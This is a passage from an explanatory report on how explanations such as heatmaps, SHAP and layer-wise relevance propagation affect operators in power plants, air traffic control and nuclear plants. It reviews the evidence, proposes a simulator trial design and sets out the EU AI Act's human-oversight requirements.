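Operators rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). All five gave the ring chart the highest rating, because it could help them decide where to send a field operator. Most gave the same rating to a chart that compared a sensor's actual trend with its expected one. They also liked a list of alarms from the same period, which the researchers had expected to be redundant. The control system already showed those alarms, but operators had to search for them.

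These reactions show that the dashboard could save operators time, but not that it would help them recognise false alarms. Dix and colleagues wanted operators to be able to judge whether an anomaly was real, but didn't give them a set of real and false anomalies to sort during the interviews, or a version of the dashboard without explanations for comparison. Operators may also have found it harder to criticise the tool because they were rating it in front of the people who had built it, and because two of the paper's five authors worked for the company that runs the plant.

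The expected trend needs particular caution because it is only the network's reconstruction, although it looks like a record of what a healthy plant would have done. If the autoencoder copies its inputs too closely, the expected trend will nearly match the faulty reading, and an operator might conclude that the sensor was fine.

The operators' main objections concerned the dashboard's feedback feature, which let them confirm or reject each anomaly so that developers could retrain the model. Some worried that certain colleagues would reject everything, which might stop the software from reporting real faults. All agreed that the AI should only alert them and never intervene by itself.

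### A heatmap for air traffic controllers

The air traffic experiment comes closest to comparing explanations with no explanation. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, recruited 11 experts and 10 students at a French aviation school. The experts, mostly instructors, averaged 15 years of operational experience, and the students were about to join a control centre. In a simulator, software detected aircraft that would come too close to each other and proposed changes of course.

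Everyone used two displays. The plain display, called BlackBox, showed the proposed paths, the instructions to give the pilots and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heatmap display also showed the alternatives the software had examined. It coloured an area green if an aircraft could fly there and stay more than seven nautical miles from the others, and red if it could not.

Apart from its colours, this heatmap has little in common with Grad-CAM or SHAP. The proposals came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible solutions, keeps mostly the better ones, and alters and combines them over many rounds. The heatmap adds up the flight paths tried in this search. It therefore shows something about the airspace, such as whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right, rather than which inputs affected a score. A controller can use that information to check the advice,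 which an attribution seldom allows.

The researchers measured mental workload with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Their workload index divides the strength of one brain rhythm at the front of the head by that of another further back. They also calculated an EEG index of acceptance and asked people to rate the displays.

| Outcome | Result with the heatmap | p-value |
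|---|---|---|
| Workload (EEG) | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher | 0.048 |
| Acceptance (EEG) | No significant difference | 0.070 |
| Expected effect on own work performance | No significant difference | 0.620 |

The two positive results are fragile. The study tested four outcomes, so the chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 by luck was well above 5%. A common correction for this requires a p-value below 0.0125, which neither result meets. Most of the variation in the workload index came from differences between people, and the display accounted for only about 1.6%. Each person completed just one scenario per display after a warm-up, so a single easy or difficult conflict could affect the result.

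Even if the heatmap reduced workload, that may not have been good. The controllers may have needed less effort because they could quickly see why the advice was safe, or because the heatmap looked convincing and they checked the advice less. Telling these apart would require scoring the controllers' decisions, including some made on bad advice. The questionnaire also asked about trust, but the paper reports statistical results only for willingness to use the tool and expected performance.

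In interviews, students generally preferred the heatmap, while the experts ultimately favoured the plain display. The experts warned that the heatmap could clutter the screen, hide critical information and fix a controller's attention on one area. The statistical test detected no difference between experts and students in the heatmap's effect on their willingness to use the tool, but the groups were so small that the test could easily have missed one.

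The experts also said that they needed more explainability before they could trust the software, which seems to contradict their preference for the display that explained less. A likely reason is that participants considered the heatmap more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. A controller could study the software's reasoning in a simulator and then work with a simpler screen.

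Some controllers, especially students, reportedly began to doubt their own solutions when the software proposed something different. Students were also more willing to use the tool with either display. This may point to a risk of overreliance, because the people most open to the advice may have been the least able to recognise when it was wrong.

### Whether controllers want explanations

Earlier air traffic research had cast doubt on the value of explanations. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these projects (ATCO stands for air traffic control officer). One of them, ARTIMATION, compared the same plain display and heatmap with a third, more detailed display. The paper reports that controllers preferred the version without an explanation, both in ARTIMATION and in a separate study by Pushparaj and colleagues.

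ARTIMATION also showed controllers SHAP values for predictions of how late a flight would take off, with red bars for factors that increased the predicted delay and green bars for those that reduced it. Controllers saw similar charts from LIME and from DALEX, another explanation tool. They preferred DALEX, but criticised all three because the charts didn't explain why the selected factors mattered in operations. For example, a bar can correctly show that a factor added four minutes to the prediction without helping a controller decide what to do. The pulp operators had similar trouble with the importance matrix.

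Another project, MAHALO, separately varied how closely the advice matched a controller's own way of resolving conflicts and how much the display revealed about the software's reasoning. According to Fennedy and colleagues, the closeness of the match measurably affected controllers' responses, but the amount of reasoning shown did not. Controllers may therefore accept advice mainly because it is what they would have done anyway.

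Fennedy and colleagues then asked a more basic question. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. For each of 11 situations, they said whether they would need an explanation. These are seven of them:

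| Situation | Controllers who needed an explanation (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Understanding why similar conflicts led to different advice | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the AI | 4 |
| Doubting whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, plus 2 on demand |
| Agreeing with the AI | 0, plus 1 on demand |

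The answers about trust conflict with the usual argument for explanations. Five of the eight controllers said an explanation was unnecessary when they doubted the system. One of them argued that someone who distrusts an AI will also be sceptical of its explanation. This is reasonable, because an explanation from the same software isn't independent evidence that the software works.

Controllers mostly wanted explanations when they had time to read them. Yet when they ranked the situations by importance, they put making sure the advice was safe first, and reports and conversations with supervisors last. The ranking differences were not statistically significant, as expected with eight people. For live traffic, controllers suggested short messages and a button marked "Why?" that they could press or ignore.

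Controllers' low demand for explanations when they agree with the AI is understandable but risky, because a controller who makes the same mistake as the software has no reason to look further. Similarly, an operator who expects a bearing fault will probably not open an explanation of a bearing alarm, even if it would show that the classifier had relied on a broken sensor. Also, what people say they need in an imagined situation may not be what would help them in a real one.

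### Explaining faults in a nuclear plant

Research on nuclear plants has produced more elaborate explanations, but the papers described here include no tests with operators. During an abnormal event, an operator has to compare many changing readings with hundreds of possible events and choose the right procedure. A classifier can narrow the search by suggesting which event is occurring.

*Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, by Shin, Kang and colleagues, describes two earlier systems that use SHAP. Park and colleagues use it to provide evidence for a diagnosis that comes partly from decision trees, while Reddy and colleagues use it to explain how uncertain the model is. In the second system, a large SHAP value for a pressure reading would mean that the reading made the model less certain, not that it pointed to a particular fault. An operator used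 to the first system's display could easily misread the second's.

Shin and colleagues built their own system on a plant simulator with 391 readings from 30 plant systems, such as the steam generator and the main turbine. They arranged the readings as an image of 38 by 50 pixels, with readings from the same plant system next to each other, so that a convolutional network could learn local patterns. One channel of the image held the current values and the other held their changes over five seconds. The network learned to distinguish normal operation from 15 abnormal events.

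To explain a diagnosis, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts with the network's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. The version they used counts only positive contributions:

$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{(a_jw_{ji})^+}{\sum_k(a_kw_{ki})^++\varepsilon}\,R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in one layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the layer before it. The activation of unit $j$ is $a_j$, and $w_{ji}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $i$. The plus sign replaces negative products with zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three units, those units would get relevances of about 7.5, 2.5 and 0. The method therefore leaves out evidence against the diagnosis, as Grad-CAM does. Shin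 and colleagues consider this an advantage, because conflicting information could confuse operators.

### Filtering an explanation through plant physics

The raw relevance map marked systems with no obvious connection to the event, so Shin and colleagues added a filter based on their model of how mass and energy flow through the plant. When the classifier identifies an event, the software enters it into the flow model and traces the paths along which its effects could spread. It gives each system the highest relevance of any of its readings, adds up the values along each path, and displays only the path with the highest total.

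These invented numbers show the filter at work on a leak in a steam generator tube:

| System | Relevance | On path A | On path B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service water | 0.9 | No | No |
| Steam generator | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Feedwater heater | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Pressuriser | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Turbine | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Total for the path | | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The operator sees path A. Service water had the highest relevance of all, but it is left out because it lies on neither path. Longer paths also have an advantage, since adding a system can't lower the total.

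Similarly, in the researchers' own test of a tube leak, the filter removed the essential service water system, which was one of the three main systems in the LRP result. The pressuriser appeared in the final list instead. The filter removed the same water system in a test with a loss of vacuum in the condenser. Shin and colleagues regard this as a success because operators would not be able to understand that system as a cause.

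But LRP had marked the service water system because the classifier's answer apparently depended on it. The classifier may have learned an accidental pattern in the simulated data, which might not hold in a real plant. A developer would want to know that, and so would an operator deciding whether to believe the diagnosis. Filtering out the service water system hides this possible flaw, which makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

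The filter is most dangerous when the diagnosis is wrong. It always starts from the event the classifier predicted, so the display can show only systems that fit that event. If the classifier misclassified a leaking valve as a leaking tube, the operator would see a physically sensible path for a tube leak, without the odd highlights that might have raised suspicion.

The published tests don't cover this. The classifier was right more than 99.9% of the time on test data from the same simulator as its training data, and the case studies show only correct diagnoses. In a deletion test, the researchers replaced the ten most relevant readings one by one with normal values. The area under the performance curve was 9.38 for LRP, 9.60 for Grad-CAM and 9.96 for plain saliency maps. Lower is better, and 10 would mean no loss of performance. LRP did best by a small margin, but the test used its raw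 relevance scores, not the filtered version that operators would see.

### Claims about operator trust

Shin and colleagues write that their concept fosters trust in the diagnostic system, but no operator tried it, and they leave a usability evaluation to future work. Shin and Lee make a similar claim in the title of *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, and their abstract describes no test with operators either.

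Shin and Lee's method is still interesting because it doesn't depend on an operator's ability to interpret a heatmap. They calculate how relevant each reading is to a diagnosis, and a second classifier uses the results to assess whether the diagnosis is trustworthy. For example, if correct diagnoses of a tube leak usually rely on the steam generator readings, a diagnosis that relied on something else could trigger a warning. This would work only if wrong diagnoses have a different pattern of relevance. It would also turn the explanation into a kind of confidence score, which a plant could check against actual outcomes.

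A more recent interface from the same research group, described in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026), gives operators several ways to question a diagnosis. It colours the systems on a plant diagram red, orange or yellow according to their contribution. It also shows other possible diagnoses with confidence levels, the time left before automatic shutdown, and warnings about faulty sensors. A table shows whether the plant meets the official conditions for starting the suggested procedure, so operators can check the diagnosis against something other than the classifier's own reasoning.

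Cho and Lee based this design on an analysis of how operators think during abnormal events rather than on a trial. They plan to connect the interface to a plant simulator and measure operators' situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. If that trial also included wrong diagnoses and had some operators work without the coloured diagram, it could show whether the diagram helps operators reject a wrong diagnosis or makes them more likely to accept it.

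## What should an operator be shown, and how would a control room test it?

A developer, an engineer reviewing an incident and an operator on shift may all use the same heatmap to make different decisions. The developer has weeks to find out whether a classifier relies on the wrong evidence. The engineer has days to work out why it raised a false alarm, and the operator may have seconds to decide what to do about a pump. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, observes that most explanations suit technical experts and give operators limited insight.

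### Developers and engineers

The evidence best supports giving attributions to developers. Saliency maps have most consistently helped people find out whether a network relied on something it shouldn't, although the maps are unreliable if nobody suspects the shortcut. A developer can partly make up for this by looking at hundreds of alarms and comparing several attribution methods. Signed values on a common scale suit this work better than heatmaps each scaled to its own maximum.

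Kathirgamanathan and colleagues built a display of this kind for their fishing-vessel classifier. Each row is a feature, such as median speed, and each column is one of ten ranges of its values. Red cells count towards a class and blue cells against it. A square inside each cell grows with the number of the model's 9,515 decision rules that use that range to predict the class. A large square in a blue cell therefore points to a contradiction between the rules and the attribution. The display can show up to three attribution methods side by side. Changing the feature and rerunning the model would settle a contradiction better than the domain knowledge the researchers rely on. They did not test the display with users, and it contains far too much for an operator to read during an alarm.

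An engineer reviewing an incident usually has a narrower question, such as why the classifier chose a bearing fault over cavitation at 02:14. A map of the difference between the two class scores addresses this, and so do SHAP values against a stated background, such as the same pump at the same load. The engineer can then replace the highlighted readings and see whether the classification changes. This requires the plant to store the input, the model version, the background data and the software settings, because each affects the result. The plant should also keep a copy of what the operator saw. The case for giving engineers attributions is inferred from studies of other tasks, since none of the plant studies tested an incident review.

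The evidence doesn't support showing operators a heatmap beside every alarm. In decisions about the world, explanations have added little to the AI's answer, and highlights have made some people accept that answer faster. The EXPLAIN Project also notes that operators often don't separate the model from its explanation. A misplaced Grad-CAM highlight could therefore discredit a correct alarm, and a tidy one could make a wrong alarm more believable. A more modest option is to use the attributions to select which sensor traces the screen opens first, without showing colours or percentages.

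### Other things the screen could show

Few studies have tested the alternatives on operators either. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) analysed 25 recent studies that dealt with situation awareness, trust or explainability. Only seven addressed explainability, and 11 involved users in the evaluation.

| Display | What an operator can check with it | Evidence from people |
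|---|---|---|
| Raw trends of the marked channels | Whether a reading froze, jumped or drifted | Some plant operators used sensor importance to decide where to look |
| Expected against actual signal | When a deviation began and how large it is | Most of five power-plant operators gave it the top rating |
| Similar past cases | Whether the current trace resembles a confirmed fault | Pulp operators liked it, and similar pictures helped people judging meals catch errors |
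| Warning of unfamiliar input | Whether the plant is running in an unusual way | No scored test with operators in the studies described here |
| Calibrated confidence | Nothing about this alarm, though the plant can check the figure against its records | Helped people adjust how often they agreed with an AI |

The plant operators' decisions went unscored in every case, so the table mostly compares preferences.

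*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, built for circulating water pumps at nuclear plants, that includes several of these displays. One tab shows a prediction for each measured quantity. A separate plot combines several signals so an operator can see whether they move together. The tool adjusts the level of detail to the user. Its design follows the practice at nuclear plants of never basing a decision on a single source of data.

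Walker and colleagues surveyed people at a nuclear instrumentation conference about the tool. They concluded that users would probably act on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm, as long as the tool gave them enough information to trust it. A conference audience doesn't represent operators on shift well, but the answers suggest that people may care more about evidence on the pump than about how the model works.

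Showing raw trends only for the channels that the classifier used limits the operator to the same evidence. For a bearing alarm, the screen should also show the bearing temperature, whatever its attribution. Engineers can choose such channels in advance for each type of fault.

An expected signal reconstructed by a network may follow a faulty reading too closely, as with the power-plant dashboard. A recording of the same pump, made when it was healthy and under the same load, is easier to check, but it goes out of date when a repair changes how the pump normally runs.

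Past cases need confirmed outcomes, and they should include false alarms. Suppose that of the ten most similar earlier alarms, three came from damaged bearings, one came from a loose sensor, and six were never explained. The operator learns that a damaged bearing is possible but not the most likely outcome, and that the sensor is worth checking. If the software searched only confirmed bearing faults, all ten matches would be damaged bearings, whatever had caused the new alarm.

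To warn operators about unfamiliar input, a system compares the current readings with the training data. Walker and colleagues used the Chebyshev distance for this, which is the largest difference on any single measurement. Suppose the most similar minute in the training data differs from the current one by 1.2 standard deviations in vibration, 0.4 in temperature and 4.5 in pressure. The distance is 4.5, and the operator can see that pressure is the unusual reading. They may know why, for example that the second pump is out of service.

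A real fault can produce readings that the training data lack, so an alarm on an unfamiliar input may still be correct. Warning operators that an input is unfamiliar is useful only if the model makes larger errors on such inputs. Walker and colleagues plotted prediction error against distance for several models, and a plant could draw the same graph for its own classifier before adding the warning to a screen.

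Confidence is calibrated if about 80 of every 100 alarms with a stated confidence of 80% turn out to be real. Calibration can fail when faults are rarer in the plant than in the training data. Suppose developers trained a classifier on equal numbers of healthy and faulty minutes, and its confidence is accurate for that mix. An alarm with 90% confidence then has nine-to-one odds of being real. In a plant where one minute in a thousand contains a fault, those odds fall to 9 to 999, so fewer than one such alarm in a hundred is real. Developers can correct the stated confidence if they know how common faults are, and then check it against maintenance records.

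The screen could also show what to check next. Walker and colleagues propose calculating the value of new information, meaning how much a further check would improve the decision. Suppose an alarm has a 30% chance of being real, replacing the bearing costs €10,000, and ignoring a real fault costs €50,000. Ignoring the alarm costs €15,000 on average, so without a check it is better to replace the bearing. An inspection that always gave the right answer would cut the average cost to €3,000, because the plant would replace only damaged bearings, so the inspection is worth up to €7,000. An operator can use this figure to decide whether to send a technician, and neither Grad-CAM nor SHAP provides it.

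### When to show an explanation

An explanation that appears with every alarm takes up attention even when nobody needs it. In the earlier example of rare faults, with 110 alarms a week, spending 20 seconds reading each explanation would take about 37 minutes a week. When that reading happens matters more than how long it takes in total, because several alarms often arrive together.

The "Why?" button that air traffic controllers suggested would avoid this drawback, but operators would seldom press it when they had made the same mistake as the classifier. Showing an explanation only when operator and classifier disagree would miss the same cases. Suppose an operator and a classifier each get 20% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 32% of cases, and in another 4% both are wrong and no explanation appears. If both rely on the same broken sensor,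 their errors are not independent, and both could be wrong in as many as 20% of cases.

Software can detect disagreement only if operators record their own judgement before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others, one that made people wait for the advice and one that showed it only on request. In an online experiment about meals, people accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a plant that chose its display by asking operators what they liked might reject the most effective one.

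At 45 seconds per alarm, asking for the operator's judgement first would take about 83 minutes a week for 110 alarms, or four minutes in each of 21 shifts. That is manageable on a quiet night, but if ten alarms arrive within ten minutes, the operator would spend seven and a half of them recording first judgements. The step therefore suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to take a pump out of service, and the software should skip it when many alarms arrive close together. A single keystroke for "fault", "no fault" or "can't tell" would keep it short. The records would also show later which alarms operators could judge without the classifier.

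These findings suggest a sequence for slower decisions. The screen first shows the relevant trends, and the operator enters a judgement. The classifier's answer then appears with its calibrated confidence and any warning about unfamiliar input. Past cases appear on request, or automatically if the operator and classifier disagree. Nobody has tested this sequence in a control room, so a plant should test it the same way it would test a heatmap.

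### A trial in the simulator

Walker and colleagues plan to compare an interface that shows the model's recommendation with one that doesn't. This can test whether the model helps, but not whether an explanation adds anything. To test a heatmap, the control condition has to be AI-only support, with the same answer, confidence and trends but no heatmap.

The participants should be licensed operators, working on a simulator that lets them do what they would do in the plant, such as opening other trends or sending someone to look. They also need other duties during the test, because people overlook automation failures more often when they are busy. This is one possible plan for the alarms that each operator judges:

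| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 20 | 10 |
| Answer with its own map | 20 | 10 |
| Answer with a map from another alarm | 5 | 5 |

Half the operators should start without maps and half with them, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. The researchers should also swap the sets of alarms between conditions, in case one set is easier. At four minutes per alarm, the 70 alarms take 4 hours and 40 minutes, which fits into two sessions.

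The test should take its wrong advice from the classifier's real errors, if there are enough of them, and show the maps the classifier produced with them. An invented error with a hand-drawn map could be much easier or harder to spot than a real one. The misleading maps in the last row come from other alarms with the same predicted fault, so they look normal but mark the wrong seconds or sensors. Like the mismatched texts in the experiment on written explanations, they test whether the content of the explanation matters. Including a few faults that the classifier misses entirely would show whether operators with maps pay less attention to everything else.

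The main scores are the share of wrong advice that operators reject and the share of right advice that they reject. A plant needs both scores, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error but also reject all the right advice. The test should time operators until they take the right action, since a fast wrong response saves no time. It can measure workload with a short questionnaire after each block and by performance on the operators' other duties. Some of the studies that Mancuso and colleagues reviewed also used eye tracking and heart rate.

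Trust should be a secondary measure. Mancuso and colleagues find that control-room studies often mention trust but seldom measure it rigorously, and some only ask people to rate their trust. A trust rating is still useful alongside the other scores, because rising trust is a warning sign if operators are catching fewer errors. After the test, operators should learn which advice was wrong so that they don't apply false lessons at the plant.

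About a third of the advice in this plan is wrong, but the rate in the plant may be very different. Researchers can apply the two rejection rates to the plant's mix of right and wrong advice, but the result is only a rough forecast because people become less watchful when errors are rare. A long run of correct advice followed by one error would be more realistic, but it would yield only one useful decision per operator.

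### How many wrong alarms are enough

A shorter trial might include only two wrong alarms per condition. With 12 operators, that gives 24 decisions about wrong advice without maps and 24 with them. If the operators catch 12 errors without maps and seven with them, the catch rate falls from 50% to 29%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 48 percentage points to a rise of 6. The maps could therefore be making operators miss many more errors, or helping them slightly. Adding hundreds of alarms with correct advice wouldn't narrow this interval.

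To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a catch rate of $p_1$ to $p_2$, each condition needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

decisions about wrong advice. For a fall from 50% to 30%, $n$ is about 90. The formula assumes independent decisions, but ten decisions by one cautious operator tell us less than ten by different people. The usual correction multiplies $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of wrong alarms per operator in each condition and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With $m=10$ and $\rho=0.1$, the factor is 1.9 and the trial needs 171 decisions, or 18 operators. This may be slightly too many, because each operator works in both conditions and stable differences between people partly cancel out.

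Eighteen operators are more than any of the plant studies recruited, but they are enough to detect only a very large effect. A fall from 50% to 40% would still be serious, and detecting it takes about 730 decisions per condition, which would require 73 operators. Few plants have that many, so several would have to run the same trial and pool the results. A plant that can't do this should report the whole confidence interval, not just that it found no difference.

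### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The article doesn't name Grad-CAM, SHAP or any other method. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, and the provider can build them into the system or specify them for the plant to carry out.

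A heatmap could count as an interpretation tool. But the same paragraph requires that people can remain aware of automation bias, so a heatmap that led operators to accept more wrong advice could help meet one requirement while undermining the other. Awareness is also a weak requirement, because an operator who can describe automation bias can still accept a false alarm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and robustness, are applied. An explanation therefore can't compensate for a poor classifier.

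These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

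Whether a pump classifier is high-risk can depend on its intended purpose. According to the European Union's amendment, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software intended solely to optimise performance or improve service efficiency does not qualify. A classifier intended for planning maintenance might therefore fall outside the rules, but the same classifier might be covered if its provider intended it to protect against a loss of cooling. The Commission must add the relevant AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

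For aviation, the amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to those requirements. Separately, EASA (2026) opened a third version of its AI guidance paper for comment until 12 August 2026. The second version covered AI that assists people or cooperates with them, and the third adds advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent.

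EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable and relevant information about how an AI application arrives at its results. The definition doesn't mention Grad-CAM or SHAP, and whether an explanation meets it depends on the user. A SHAP chart may be understandable and relevant to a developer but not to a controller with two aircraft converging. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA adds that the parts of its framework work best together rather than as separate checklists. A supplier that offers a heatmap as proof of explainability would still need evidence that the system performs safely and that its users understand the heatmap.
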